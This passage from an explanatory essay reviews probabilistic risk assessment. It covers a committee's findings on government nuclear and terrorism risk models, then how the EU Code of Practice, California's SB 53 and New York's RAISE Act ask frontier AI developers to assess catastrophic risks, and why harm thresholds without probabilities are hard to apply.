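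Homeland Security has a working probabilistic risk assessment programme for terrorism that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The committee thought it met at least some standards of good practice, but couldn't tell how anyone used it to guide strategy across the government. Other agencies either didn't know about the Homeland Security and Strategic Command assessments or dismissed them. The committee didn't judge the quality of either assessment.

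Its recommendation on these methods was modest. It advised Strategic Command to share its tool more widely within the government so that other agencies could criticise and improve it, and suggested letting outside experts review the general method. Lewis and colleagues raised a similar concern about the Reactor Safety Study, complaining that too few people had been able to check it.

Neither the American nor the Russian government appears to have responded publicly to the 2013 findings on moving submarines back and lowering alert levels. Any official discussion would probably be classified, so the lack of a public response isn't evidence that officials rejected the model. Pavel Podvig's version of lower alert is also meant to be carried out in secret, so outsiders wouldn't know if one country had tried it. But none of the offices on the committee's list clearly had the job of estimating how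 likely a false alarm was to start a war, so a researcher with a better fault tree would have had no obvious place to send it.

### Laws that ask for AI risk models

Legislators have asked for AI risk assessments before there is agreement on how to produce them. The European Union's Code of Practice, which accompanies its AI Act, calls for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate and model systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define "state of the art" and that specialists have no consensus on which methods qualify.

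Two American states have passed related laws, which Jackson and colleagues summarise. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results, along with their safeguards. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report serious incidents.

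The Californian threshold specifies a size of harm but no probability. One developer might put the yearly chance of an event that large at 1% and another at 0.001%, and both could say they had assessed a catastrophic risk. Neither figure by itself would determine whether the developer could release its system.

The existing models also don't quite match California's threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single event. SaferAI's method estimates expected yearly damage, and an expected $50 million could mean a 5% chance of one $1 billion attack or 500 attacks costing $100,000 each. Only the $1 billion attack would meet the threshold. A Bayesian network built around a $1 billion event could separate these cases, but someone would first have to estimate its probabilities.

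Developers have published safety frameworks, many following commitments that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds in these frameworks as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. In September 2026 they still considered current practice insufficient for comparing the risks of different systems or measuring how much a safeguard helps.

They have an interest in that conclusion, since several of them build the models that would fill the gap, but their description of the frameworks is easy to check. Capability thresholds do have an advantage, because a company can test whether a system has crossed one without first settling disputes about attackers and damage.

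As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly cited the result of a quantified risk model to justify releasing or withholding a system, and no regulator appears to have based a decision on one. One explanation is that the modellers haven't yet offered a number for this purpose.

The Code's vague wording has some merit while the methods are changing this quickly. A law that required today's version of a Bayesian network might force companies to keep using it after researchers had found something better. But the vagueness will also make it hard for a regulator to tell whether a company has complied. One company could submit a table of risk bands, another a simulation and a third a set of written scenarios, and each could claim to be using the state of the art.
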